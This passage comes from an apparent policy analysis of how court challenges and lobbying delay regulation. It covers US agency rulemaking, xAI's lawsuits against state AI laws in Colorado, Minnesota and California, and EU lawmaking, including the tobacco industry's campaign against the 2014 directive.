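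Johnson found a much higher rate of lawsuits, 75 percent, among the economically significant rules that the EPA issued from 2001 to 2005. These made up less than 1 percent of the agency's rules, so his figure doesn't contradict Coglianese's. Together, the two findings suggest that a lawsuit becomes more likely as a rule becomes more expensive. An AI rule that could delay a model's release would therefore be more likely to be challenged in court than one that only required reports.

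Only about 29 percent of petitions against EPA rules led to a decision by a panel of judges, according to *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law* (Coglianese 2002). Many of the others ended in a settlement, which can also take years. For example, the EPA's 1994 rule on cleaner gasoline drew its first lawsuits within ten days of publication. The agency settled with a group of tank truck companies, but in early 1997 it was still reviewing the changes it had promised them. The lawsuits took up staff time, but the cleaner fuel went on sale on schedule in 1995.

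The EPA had written the gasoline rule in formal negotiations with the oil and car industries and environmental groups. Supporters of this method expected it to prevent lawsuits, but opponents still went to court over at least six of the first twelve EPA rules made this way. Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation makes lawsuits more likely.

### What happens when the agency loses

Agencies win most of the cases that reach judgment. Federal appeals courts upheld 71 percent of the 1,558 agency interpretations of law covered by *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, a study of decisions from 2003 to 2013. Johnson cites earlier studies in which courts invalidated 30 to 40 percent of the rules they reviewed.

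A court defeat often delays an agency by more than a year. The law professors Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott examined cases that appeals courts had sent back to agencies in 1984 and 1985. Daugirdas (2005) reports in *Evaluating Remand Without Vacatur* that the agencies took 17 months on average to finish the repeat proceedings. Almost two-thirds of the proceedings were finished within a year, but one in ten was still unfinished after almost five years.

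Most agencies get what they wanted in the end. Jordan (2000), in *Ossification Revisited*, found that they eventually carried out their policies in about 80 percent of the cases where courts had sent back a rule as arbitrary. Coglianese combined figures like these to estimate how often lawsuits stop the EPA altogether. He took the 26 percent of rules that opponents challenge, the 29 percent of challenges that reach a decision, the half or fewer of those that the agency loses at least in part, and the 14 percent of remands that seriously obstruct its goals:

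0.26 × 0.29 × 0.5 × 0.14 ≈ 0.005

Courts therefore block about one EPA rule in 200. Coglianese warns that the figures come from different samples.

The same method gives a rough estimate of delay. If opponents challenge 75 percent of expensive rules, 29 percent of the challenges reach judgment, the agency loses half of those, and each loss adds 17 months, the average delay is a little under two months. If every challenge went to judgment and agencies lost 40 percent, the average would be about five months. Both are small compared with the five and a half years that the EPA typically needed for a rule on toxic air pollutants. But the delay is very uneven, with most rules losing no time and a few losing years.

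When an agency loses in court, the length of the delay also depends on what the court does with the flawed rule. Since the 1970s, judges in Washington have sometimes sent a rule back to the agency without annulling it, partly because they worried that a minor mistake could derail an important programme, as *Remand Without Vacatur in a Changing Environment* explains. The court weighs how serious the flaw is against how much disruption annulment would cause. A rule sent back this way stays in force while the agency repairs it, so opponents gain little time. Daugirdas found that agencies respond slowly to these orders and occasionally don't respond at all.

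Challenges to many rules start in a trial court. If that court sends a rule back to the agency, usually only the agency may appeal immediately, according to Environmental Forum's *The Shadow Rule* (2025). Everyone else has to wait for the agency's new decision. An advocacy group that had helped defend an AI safety rule would then depend on the agency to appeal, and the agency might no longer want the rule.

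### The mercury rule and the Clean Power Plan

Two EPA rules for power plants show how much difference a stay can make. In 2012 the agency published limits on mercury and other toxic emissions. Companies and states sued, but no court stayed the limits, and the main compliance date passed in April 2015. That June the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA should have considered costs before deciding to regulate.

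By then the victory was of little use to the industry. Most of the utilities that had sued had already invested in the equipment, so they asked the appeals court to leave the limits in force (Glicksman and Hammond 2017, *Agency Behavior and Discretion on Remand*). The EPA published a new justification in April 2016, ten months after losing the case, and the limits never lapsed.

The Clean Power Plan was the EPA's first attempt to limit carbon dioxide from existing power plants nationwide. The agency finished it in August 2015 and published it on 23 October. The plan would have cut the power industry's emissions to 32 percent below their 2005 level by 2030, with the first reductions due in 2022. More than two dozen states and many companies sued.

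The appeals court in Washington refused a stay on 21 January 2016. The challengers went to the Supreme Court and argued that the mercury limits showed a victory without a stay could come too late. On 9 February the justices voted five to four to suspend the plan, without giving reasons. The Court had apparently never suspended a regulation before an appeals court had ruled on it. Justice Antonin Scalia, who voted with the majority, died four days later.

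Ten appeals judges heard the case that September but had not ruled when President Trump took office in January 2017. The new administration was then responsible for defending rules it had promised to undo (Revesz, 2018). In April 2017 the court put the case on hold at the government's request, and in June 2019 the EPA repealed the plan. An appeals court annulled the repeal in January 2021. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that the agency had no power to make the industry shift from coal to cleaner sources, which was the plan's central method, and no power plant ever had to comply with the plan.

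The stay lasted 40 months until the repeal, but it saved power plants less than its length suggests, because their first reductions weren't due until 2022. It mainly stopped states from preparing. Without it, they would have had to submit plans or ask for extensions by September 2016, and the industry might have begun investing in compliance, as it had under the mercury limits. The lawsuit was probably not just a delay tactic, since the challengers had a serious legal objection and eventually won on it.

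The delay did less environmental harm than either side had expected. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out in her 2022 dissent that market forces alone had led the industry to meet the plan's national target. Delaying an AI rule could likewise do less harm than expected if developers adopted its safeguards for their own reasons, but nobody could count on that.

Lawsuits that last past an election still give a new administration a way to drop its predecessor's rules. In April 2025 the D.C. Circuit put the cases over the EPA's ozone plan on hold. Judge Neomi Rao noted in her statement in *United States Steel Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) that the EPA had begun to review its rules in light of new priorities. The Department of Justice went further in its *Respondents' Motion for Vacatur*, asking the court to annul the EPA's 2024 limit on fine soot after the judges had already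 heard the case. If a court grants such a request, the agency can get rid of a rule without the public comment that a repeal normally requires.

### Preparing for a lawsuit

An agency must fully justify a rule on the day it adopts it, because courts won't accept reasons the agency thinks of later. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2025) argues that this makes agencies waste time on impenetrable explanations and encourages companies to bloat the process. The article proposes letting agencies add to their reasons in court.

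Courts require OSHA to prove industry by industry that its rules are feasible, which is the clearest example of work that courts impose. For most agencies, researchers can't easily tell which work the courts cause and which a careful agency would do anyway.

Carrigan and Mills studied economically significant rules that agencies proposed between 2007 and 2010. When an agency finished a rule one standard deviation faster, the chance that a court would set aside at least part of it rose by more than seven percentage points. The increase may partly reflect rushed work and pressure to finish controversial rules before an election.

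If a court defeat delays a rule by 17 months, a seven-percentage-point higher risk of defeat adds about 1.2 months of delay on average. An agency that cared only about speed would therefore gain by finishing, say, six months sooner and accepting the risk. But a defeat can leave the rewriting to a hostile administration. If that delays the rule by four years, the same added risk adds about 3.4 months on average. Extra preparation would help less for an AI rule that Congress had ordered and both parties supported.

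Agencies may also stop writing rules. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets US car safety standards, did this after "devastating" defeats in court in the early 1970s. In their account, it issued no new safety standards after 1976 and turned to recalling defective cars, an approach courts treated more favourably.

Coglianese replied that the agency's safety rules grew from 218 pages in 1976 to 484 in 1996. The rules cost at most about $200 per car before the defeats and nearly $900 by 1984. His figures make a complete retreat unlikely, but they don't show that the agency was as ambitious as before. Amendments to old standards can add pages, and some of the 1984 cost may have come from standards adopted years earlier.

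The prospect of a challenge sometimes makes agencies work faster. Revesz (2025) describes in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* how the Biden administration tried to finish its priority rules by the spring of 2024 rather than late in the year. Finishing early protected them from the Congressional Review Act, which lets a new Congress cancel rules issued late in the previous Congress by simple majority. Agencies also wrote more detailed clauses to save the rest of a rule if a court struck down one part, and explained more fully how their rules built on earlier ones. This extra drafting takes some time, but much less than a second rulemaking.

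### What the Supreme Court has changed

Most of these figures predate 2024, when the Supreme Court made agencies easier to sue and perhaps easier to defeat in court. That June, *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency.

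The end of Chevron deference could lower agencies' win rate a lot or hardly at all. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* found that agencies won almost 25 percentage points more often when judges applied the doctrine, which they did in 77 percent of cases. If deference caused that whole gap, ending it would cut agencies' overall win rate by about 19 points, from 71 to 52 percent. But judges may have mentioned deference mostly in cases where they already agreed with the agency, in which case ending it would have little effect.

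*Deference Realities* (2026) points to a much smaller effect. Language models trained on cases labelled by legal experts classified outcomes among roughly 500,000 published decisions since 1875. Agencies didn't consistently win more often when courts became more deferential after 1937 or after *Chevron*. The article suggests that judges lack the time to re-examine most agency decisions and can find a way around any doctrine in the few cases they care about.

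Agencies can win in court at a steady rate even if deference changes the rules they write. If agencies wrote bolder rules when courts deferred to them, they could have lost just as often while getting more of what they wanted. *Deference Realities* acknowledges this problem and tries to set limits on it. After *Loper Bright*, agencies might write weaker, more cautious rules, which would keep their win rate up.

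*West Virginia v. EPA* may matter more for AI. It requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress when it finds a new and transformative power in an old statute. The Commerce Department based its 2024 reporting proposal on the Defense Production Act of 1950, so opponents would have had an obvious argument, although a duty to report is much less drastic than restructuring an industry. An agency acting under a new AI statute with specific powers would be much safer from this kind of challenge.

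In *Corner Post*, decided in July 2024, the Supreme Court held that the six years a challenger generally has to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act start when the rule injures that challenger. A truck stop that opened in 2018 could therefore challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees, and an AI company founded in 2036 could likewise challenge a rule from 2028. The decision doesn't delay a rule at the start, but it can leave the rule open to new lawsuits indefinitely. Some statutes set their own deadlines, such as the Clean Air Act, which normally gives challengers 60 days.

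In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which block a government policy even for people who haven't sued. It left open whether judges may still annul a rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, so challengers to agency rules can still seek their most important remedy. Clopton, Sohoni and Stiglitz (2024) had pointed out in *Nationwide Injunctions and Federal Regulatory Programs* that most debate over these injunctions neglected their effect on rulemaking.

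Limiting injunctions to the plaintiffs would protect a frontier AI rule less than it would protect a rule that covers thousands of firms. If a rule covers 15 developers, all 15 can join a lawsuit, or a trade association can sue for its members. Limited injunctions could even encourage lawsuits, because a developer that won one could release its models sooner while its rivals still had to comply.

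A challenge's chance of success also depends on which court hears it. Revesz describes how state attorneys general now routinely sue administrations of the other party. Republican attorneys general often sued the Biden administration in parts of the South where a single judge hears nearly every case, which let them choose a sympathetic judge. Opponents of an AI rule could do the same unless Congress specified which court would hear challenges. Challenges to nationwide air pollution rules, for example, must go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

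### What review catches

The history of airbags shows both the harm court review can do and why it exists. Daugirdas cites an estimate by the car safety agency that thousands of people would have survived between 1972 and 1987 if a court had not annulled a rule requiring automatic protection, such as airbags. This overstates the court's responsibility, because the government adopted a new requirement in 1977 and repealed it in 1981, under a president who had promised to deregulate the car industry.

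An insurance company sued over the repeal. In 1983 all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the agency had failed to explain why it dropped airbags as an option, and the government issued a new requirement the next year. Critics blame the duty to give reasons for slowing new safety rules, but in this case it kept an agency from abandoning an old one without a good explanation.

President Trump's first administration won only 23 percent of the court challenges to its agencies' actions, while earlier administrations had won about 70 percent, according to *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021). Many of the losing actions repealed or postponed existing rules. Opponents chose which actions to challenge, so the rate doesn't cover everything the administration did, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 47 points. An AI safety rule would need the same protection from the courts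 if a later administration wanted to drop it.

Court review also protects companies from flawed rules. An AI regulator might require a test that doesn't measure what it claims to, or set a threshold that exempts the developer with the best political connections. Companies can object in comments, but without court review the agency could ignore them. Quick review without an automatic stay would keep most of that protection, since a flawed rule would bind companies for months rather than years.

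### Suits against slow agencies

People who want a rule can also go to court. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges order an agency to take action it has "unreasonably delayed". Companies also use this provision. In 2015 a federal judge found that the Interior Department had spent 29 years unreasonably delaying a decision on a natural gas permit, and gave the department three weeks to propose a fast schedule.

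These lawsuits can also be slow. Environmental groups had petitioned the EPA to ban chlorpyrifos, a pesticide that can harm children's developing brains. In 2013 an appeals court declined to order the agency to answer the petition because it had a concrete plan to do so by February 2014. The EPA missed that date and several later ones. In the 2015 opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Rulemaking*, Judge Margaret McKeown compared the delay to a Senate filibuster. The court eventually ordered a final decision by March 2017.

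By the time the environmental groups had forced the EPA to decide, a new administration was in charge, which refused the ban. In 2021 the same appeals court ordered the agency to withdraw or change its permission for chlorpyrifos residues on food. The EPA withdrew it that August, but farm groups sued, and another appeals court annulled the withdrawal in 2023, leaving the matter unsettled.

Courts are more useful against delay when a statute sets a date, because agencies usually meet deadlines that a court has ordered. In 2004 the Supreme Court limited suits over delay to specific actions that the law requires an agency to take. An advocacy group could therefore sue if an agency missed one of the 180-day deadlines in the pending FRONTIER Act, provided the final law made them binding. The group couldn't use such a suit to force AI regulation that no statute required.

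## Lawsuits against state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois wrote their frontier AI duties into statutes, so a company that wants to delay them in court has to challenge the statutes rather than an agency rule. A company can challenge a rule by arguing that the agency ignored a comment or explained its choice badly. Legislatures don't have to answer comments or give reasons, so challenges to statutes usually rest on the federal Constitution. A state that loses can't fix the problem with a better explanation and needs to pass a new law.

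These lawsuits can last for years, so the parties fight hardest at the start, over a preliminary injunction. This is a court order that blocks enforcement until the judge decides whether the law is valid. A company that mainly wants delay may value the injunction more than the final judgment.

### The test for blocking a law early

The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The challenger must show that:

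- it will probably win the case;
- without an injunction, it will probably suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment couldn't make good;
- the harm it faces outweighs the harm an injunction would do to the other side;
- an injunction would be in the public interest.

When a government is the defendant, courts merge the last two questions. Regional appeals courts also apply the test differently. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, may accept "serious questions" about a law's validity if the balance of harm tips sharply towards the challenger. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, requires a stronger case than usual to block a state statute.

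Free speech claims have an advantage when a company seeks a preliminary injunction, because the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm. A company that convinces a judge that a law probably violates the First Amendment has shown most of what it needs to get the injunction. This may be one reason AI companies describe regulation of their products as regulation of speech.

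A company can sue before anyone enforces the law against it, as long as the threat of enforcement is credible. When Elon Musk's xAI challenged a California law on training data, the state's refusal to rule out enforcing it against the company was enough to let the case go ahead, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

### The December 2025 executive order

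The federal government, like private companies, has moved to challenge state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to act against those that conflicted with his policy. Under the order, the attorney general set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department on 9 January 2026 to challenge such laws in court. The Commerce Department had until 11 March to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The order also threatened to withhold funding from states that regulate AI, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

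An executive order can't cancel a state law. That takes a court ruling, an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorised, so the order depended on agencies and courts. Commerce missed its March deadline and still hadn't published the list in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group. The Federal Communications Commission was supposed to consider a national disclosure standard within 90 days of the list's publication, so it was waiting for Commerce. The Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late with a statement on which state laws federal consumer law overrides.

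The task force's work in court moved faster. Its first visible action was to join a lawsuit against Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order had named.

### How Colorado's AI Act never took effect

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. It did not address frontier models or catastrophic risk. It would have required companies that built or used the covered systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and companies that used them to assess their impact as well. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it. They failed to agree on changes in 2025, and in a special session that August they only moved its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

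xAI sued on 9 April 2026, 82 days before the new date. As Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) explain in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI claimed that the act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and violated the right to equal protection. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to intervene, relying only on equal protection. It argued that the act would force developers to discriminate in order to avoid unequal outcomes.

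That same day Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who had criticised the act but was responsible for defending it, joined xAI in asking for a pause. Weiser's office said it wouldn't write rules until the legislative session ended, and wouldn't enforce the act or any replacement until the rules were final. A magistrate judge approved the pause on 27 April. The law firm Proskauer quotes the order as barring enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which the company must file within 28 days of the final rules.

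xAI therefore got its pause in 18 days without having to show that any of its claims would succeed. The Washington Legal Foundation counts the case as the task force's first win, but the state had agreed to the pause and the judge never decided whether the act was constitutional.

Legislators introduced a narrower replacement on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them, explain the tool's role if the decision goes against them, and in some cases offer a human review. The replacement dropped the duty of care, the impact assessments, the risk management programmes and the reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group. EPIC points out that this may make some or all of xAI's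 claims moot.

### What the lawsuit changed in Colorado

The lawsuit does not seem to have caused the last six months of the act's eleven-month delay. The governor's working group published its proposal on 17 March, 23 days before xAI sued, after about six months of consultation. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, that proposal already narrowed the act substantially and moved its start to 1 January 2027. The final law was tougher than the proposal in at least one respect, since it gives companies 60 days to fix a violation instead of 90.

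Priebe and Riley (2026) conclude in *Colorado's AI Reset* that business pressure and the working group drove the changes, while the lawsuit and federal hostility affected the pace of the final two weeks. Squire Patton Boggs attributes more of the changes to pressure from the Trump administration.

The lawsuit probably added little or no delay of its own, and its main effect may have been to make the rewrite more likely to pass that spring. Earlier attempts had failed, and nobody had introduced a bill when the court approved the pause, although the session was due to end on 13 May. Unless legislators rewrote the 2024 act or postponed it again, it would have taken effect on 30 June. However, the pause also gave them less reason to hurry, because the attorney general had already promised not to enforce the act.

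The earlier postponement helped the act's opponents more. If the act had taken effect on 1 February, companies would have been complying with it for three months by the time legislators took up the replacement, and some might have lost interest in removing requirements they had already paid to meet, as utilities did with the EPA's mercury limits.

### Colorado's unfinished rules

The replacement law requires the attorney general to adopt rules before it takes effect. His office proposed them on 11 August, leaving less than five months for comments, a hearing and a final version. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of "materially influence", the term that determines which tools the law covers. The first includes any tool whose output has more than a trivial effect on the decision, while the second includes only tools whose output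 is a substantial factor. A company whose staff rely mainly on other evidence could therefore be covered under the first definition but not the second.

At the hearing on 26 October, business groups complained that companies would have too little time to comply. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months after the final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). If the state grants this request and adopts the rules in late December, companies won't have to comply until the end of 2027, almost two years after the 2024 act's original compliance date.

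The request would gain time, but it doesn't look like a pure delay tactic. Companies were still waiting for the final rules, and the Chamber had raised concerns in September. The Chamber also proposed alternatives, such as applying the most important duties first. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a policy that he or a successor could change.

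The court's pause was still in place in early October, according to the journalist Jordan Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the start date. By late November, Colorado had apparently not adopted final rules, and xAI had not filed a new request for an injunction.

The order pausing enforcement of the 2024 act could also delay enforcement of its replacement, because the order's timetable runs from the final rules under any law that replaces the act. If the state adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI uses its full 28 days, and the judge takes 37 days to rule, as a Minnesota judge did in another xAI case, enforcement could begin on 20 March 2027 at the earliest. The pause should end sooner if xAI decides that the narrower law isn't worth challenging. Lawyers also disagree about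 whom the attorney general's promise protects. Cooper and colleagues describe it as covering xAI, but the wording that Proskauer quotes isn't limited to xAI.

### Minnesota and California, where xAI sued late

Minnesota's law on "nudification" tools also falls outside frontier safety. It bars companies from letting people use AI to make realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo doesn't. Penalties can reach $500,000 per violation. The governor signed it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 August.

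xAI sued on 27 July and asked for emergency relief two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July because xAI had waited almost three months after the signing, which suggested that the harm was "not immediate". On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because of that wait and because he found no irreparable harm. He didn't rule on whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to the docket summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

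xAI appealed the same day and won. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the ban on hold while it considers the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The state had been able to enforce the ban for 62 days. xAI had asked for protection only for itself, so Minnesota may still be able to enforce the ban against other companies, although news reports described the whole law as on hold.

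xAI had a serious legal argument. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that the ban doesn't require the person in the picture to have objected, so it could cover people who edit photos of themselves. The civil liberties group ACLU of Minnesota had supported an earlier version of the bill but turned against the final one. Techdirt also notes that companies often sue shortly before a law takes effect, so the timing alone doesn't show bad faith. A late lawsuit can put pressure on a judge to freeze the law while there is no time to study it. In the trial court, xAI's timing had the opposite effect.

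The company had been even later in California. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The governor signed it in September 2024, and xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. Judge Jesus Bernal refused an injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

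| State law | Signed | xAI sued | First ruling | Effect on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | September 2024 | 3 days before the start date | Injunction refused after 65 days | None so far |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | 82 days before | Pause by agreement after 18 days | Replaced before it started |
| Minnesota nudification ban | May 2026 | 5 days before | Emergency order refused after 4 days | On hold since 2 October, after 62 days in force |

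The three cases, all brought by one company, show how much the result depends on who is defending the law, though they can't show how often such lawsuits succeed. Colorado's attorney general agreed to a pause, while California and Minnesota fought the injunctions. In the Ninth Circuit, more than eight months passed between the injunction ruling and the appeal hearing. If the Eighth Circuit is as slow, Minnesota's ban could be on hold until at least the middle of 2027.

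### Whether the frontier laws are next

Nobody appears to have sued over California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act as of early December 2026. The same is probably true of Illinois's SB 315, whose first duties don't start until January. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, so a company has little hope of claiming an emergency now. The leading developers also had less to gain from a lawsuit because they already had safety frameworks.

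Rules that make developers publish their views on risk are the most vulnerable to lawsuits. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, courts are lenient with laws that make a company disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its products. They are much stricter when a law makes a company give an opinion on a disputed subject, and few such laws survive.

The California training data case tests where that line falls. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they give buyers information about the product, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. But he warned that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as quoted by the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank.

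Two other Ninth Circuit rulings show the risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court reversed a lower court's refusal to block a California law that required large social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. Judge Smith wrote for the panel that the reports went beyond commercial speech. On 9 November 2026, the court allowed California to require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it temporarily blocked requirements to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

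SB 53's published summaries of catastrophic risk assessments look more like the blocked climate risk reports than the emissions figures. A developer could argue that the state is making it discuss a contested danger in the state's own terms, since the statute defines catastrophic risk. California could answer that developers choose their own methods and may conclude that the risk is low, and that a company's test results are facts about its product. The law also lets developers redact trade secrets, which weakens the kind of property claim xAI made against AB 2013.

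Other duties are less vulnerable to free-speech challenges. Incident reports mostly contain facts and go to the government. Protecting whistleblowers and following a safety framework are conduct, even if publishing the framework is speech. Illinois's audits are mostly conduct too, though any duty to publish the findings would be easier to challenge. The climate ruling shows that a court can block one duty and leave the rest of a law in force, so a successful lawsuit might stop the risk summaries without affecting the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines for reporting incidents.

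A claim based on interstate commerce looks weaker. The Constitution stops states from favouring their own businesses or placing a burden on trade that clearly outweighs the local benefit. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork, even though most of the farms it affected were in other states. The frontier laws apply equally to developers inside and outside each state, and a developer can satisfy both California and New York by meeting the shorter reporting deadline. The claim would be stronger if states required incompatible tests, or if one state could delay a release nationwide. The Justice Department's task force has instructions to bring commerce claims, but the department's complaint against Colorado didn't include one. The equal protection argument in that complaint would be hard to reuse against the frontier laws, because they don't regulate discrimination.

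New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January. A challenger who files as late as xAI did in California and Minnesota would sue in the last week of December. The governor signed the original act in December 2025, so the state could make the objection that persuaded Judge Frank, that the challenger waited too long. The Eighth Circuit's order suggests that this objection won't always keep a law in force.

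## Delay in the European Union, and the postponement of the AI Act

A company that wants to delay a US state law can ask a judge to block it days before it takes effect, as xAI did in Minnesota. EU courts rarely grant such requests, so opponents of EU laws concentrate on lobbying officials and legislators. Tobacco companies, for example, slowed the drafting of a 2014 EU law on cigarettes. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to sixteen months shortly before the first were due to start, though lobbying explains only part of that delay.

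### How long EU legislation takes

Researchers usually measure how long an EU law takes from the day the Commission publishes the proposal to the day the Parliament and the Council sign the law. *In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026) examined 2,139 proposals that legislators had adopted or were still considering between July 1999 and August 2024. The adopted laws took 639 days on average, or about 21 months, and one in ten took more than three years. The AI Act took 1,149 days, which puts it in the slowest tenth. The sample leaves out 260 proposals that the Commission withdrew or the legislators rejected. Like most US averages, the 639-day average therefore excludes any proposal that delay may have killed.

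Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* tracked 1,262 proposals for directives, which are EU laws that each country must write into its own law. The median time to adoption fell from 1,177 days for those proposed in 1974 to 236 days for those proposed in 1978. It rose again from 1979, and by 1994 the Council was almost as slow as it had ever been. Most observers had expected the 1987 treaty changes, which let governments decide more issues by majority vote, to speed up lawmaking. Golub (2007) later found that majority voting did speed up the most important laws, but that giving the Parliament more power slowed them down.

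*Ideological congruency and decision-making speed* (Klüver and Sagarzazu, 2013) found that laws took longer to pass when the EU's institutions were further apart ideologically. Bressanelli and colleagues found that legislators worked faster on laws that national leaders had named as priorities at their summits, mainly in the early stages. *Time to Decide* (Toshkov and Rasmussen, 2012) found that the Parliament took about 10 months on average to adopt its first position, and about 11 percent less time if the proposal only amended or codified an existing law.

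None of these studies measures lobbying. If a company persuaded a large government to oppose a proposal, the statistics would include the resulting disagreement but not its cause. The studies' measurements also begin too late to show what happens inside the Commission.

### The tobacco industry's campaign

The 2014 Tobacco Products Directive required picture warnings covering 65 percent of each cigarette pack and banned most flavours. *The revision of the 2014 European tobacco products directive* (Peeters, Costa et al., 2015) reconstructs the industry's campaign against the directive from four interviews, 28 leaked Philip Morris International documents, and 581 official documents, most of them obtained through freedom of information requests.

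PMI wrote in its documents that its approach was to "Push" the proposal, meaning amend it, or "Delay" it, and to block the options it considered extreme. The documents are direct evidence of the company's motives, which researchers usually have to infer. PMI employed more than 160 lobbyists, while health groups in Brussels had the equivalent of five full-time staff working on the directive. By August 2012, four months before the Commission published its proposal, PMI's lobbyists had met 257 of the Parliament's 754 members.

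The revision spent three years longer in the Commission than the previous tobacco directive had. The Parliament and the Council took the same time over both. The Commission had planned to finish assessing the law's impact by late 2010 but finished in mid-2012. Peeters and colleagues suggest two causes for the delay. After the industry attacked a study by the research organisation RAND Europe, the Commission's health department commissioned two more studies. The department also held a public consultation that drew more than 85,000 replies.

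Three further delays followed in 2012, when the health department was ready to consult the rest of the Commission. In August, the Commission's top civil servant and the head of its legal service asked for a postponement, saying substantial issues needed more attention. Senior officials then wanted to wait until after an October summit. Days before the new date, the Commission's president forced the health commissioner, John Dalli, to resign over a lobbying scandal, but Dalli denied wrongdoing. The consultation began on 30 November, three months late. By then the health department had dropped plain packaging and a ban on displaying cigarettes in shops, the two measures the industry most feared.

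The three extra years overstate the delay the industry caused. The earlier directive needed only a brief impact assessment, but by 2009 the Commission expected a full one for a law of this kind, so the revision would have taken longer anyway. A better upper limit on the industry's effect is how far the assessment fell behind the Commission's own timetable, about a year and a half. *Quantifying the influence of the tobacco industry on EU governance* (Costa, Gilmore and colleagues, 2014) similarly puts the delay at more than a year. Letters and emails document the final three months of delay in detail, but Dalli's resignation caused some of it.

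The campaign also seems to have changed the law's content. Costa and colleagues compared the wording of successive drafts with submissions from both sides, on a scale from 0 (tobacco industry) to 1 (health groups). The 2010 consultation paper scored 0.52, the Commission's proposal 0.45 and the final law 0.40. Word counts are crude evidence, but the shift is consistent with the removal of the two measures.

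After the Commission published its proposal, the industry's delay tactics mostly failed. PMI tried to get national parliaments to trigger a formal objection, but only seven complained. It also wanted a more business-friendly committee to share control of the proposal in the Parliament. Members told Peeters and colleagues that the scandal over Dalli had united the parties behind the law. The law passed 470 days after the proposal, so a study that measured delay from the proposal would classify "the most lobbied dossier in the history of the EU institutions" as faster than average. There was still little time to spare, because legislators finished in April 2014, and the Parliament had elections in May.

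### Floods of replies to consultations

Fifty-seven percent of the 85,000 replies to the tobacco consultation were duplicates. The Commission attributed the surge to industry-led campaigns in Italy and Poland, and PMI's documents show that it knew of most of the replies. Commission staff do not have to answer every point, but they still had to sort the replies. Ten people spending five minutes on each of the roughly 36,000 replies that were not duplicates would need about eight weeks, and somewhat longer with translation, which is a small part of the year-and-a-half delay.

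In 2018, 4.6 million people, most of them in Germany, replied to a Commission consultation on ending seasonal clock changes, the most responses to any Commission consultation so far. The responses did not delay the Commission, which proposed ending the changes less than a month after the consultation closed. National governments then failed to agree, and the proposal stalled in the Council for years.

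Statistical studies suggest that consultations slow legislation somewhat. Rasmussen and Toshkov (2013), in *The effect of stakeholder involvement on legislative duration*, found that legislators took longer to reach a deal when the Commission had consulted outsiders beforehand. But open consultations, which anyone can flood with replies, were followed by no more delay than restricted ones, so the number of replies is probably not the main reason. Consultations may alert opponents early, or the Commission may consult more on laws that were going to be contentious anyway.

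*In over their heads* (Chalmers, 2014) covers more than 750 proposals from 2009 to 2013 and apparently also finds that consultations lengthened the process, though less so when officials had enough staff to process the replies. This suggests that hiring more staff to read replies would recover some of the lost time without excluding anyone.

### Chemicals and the value of a pending application

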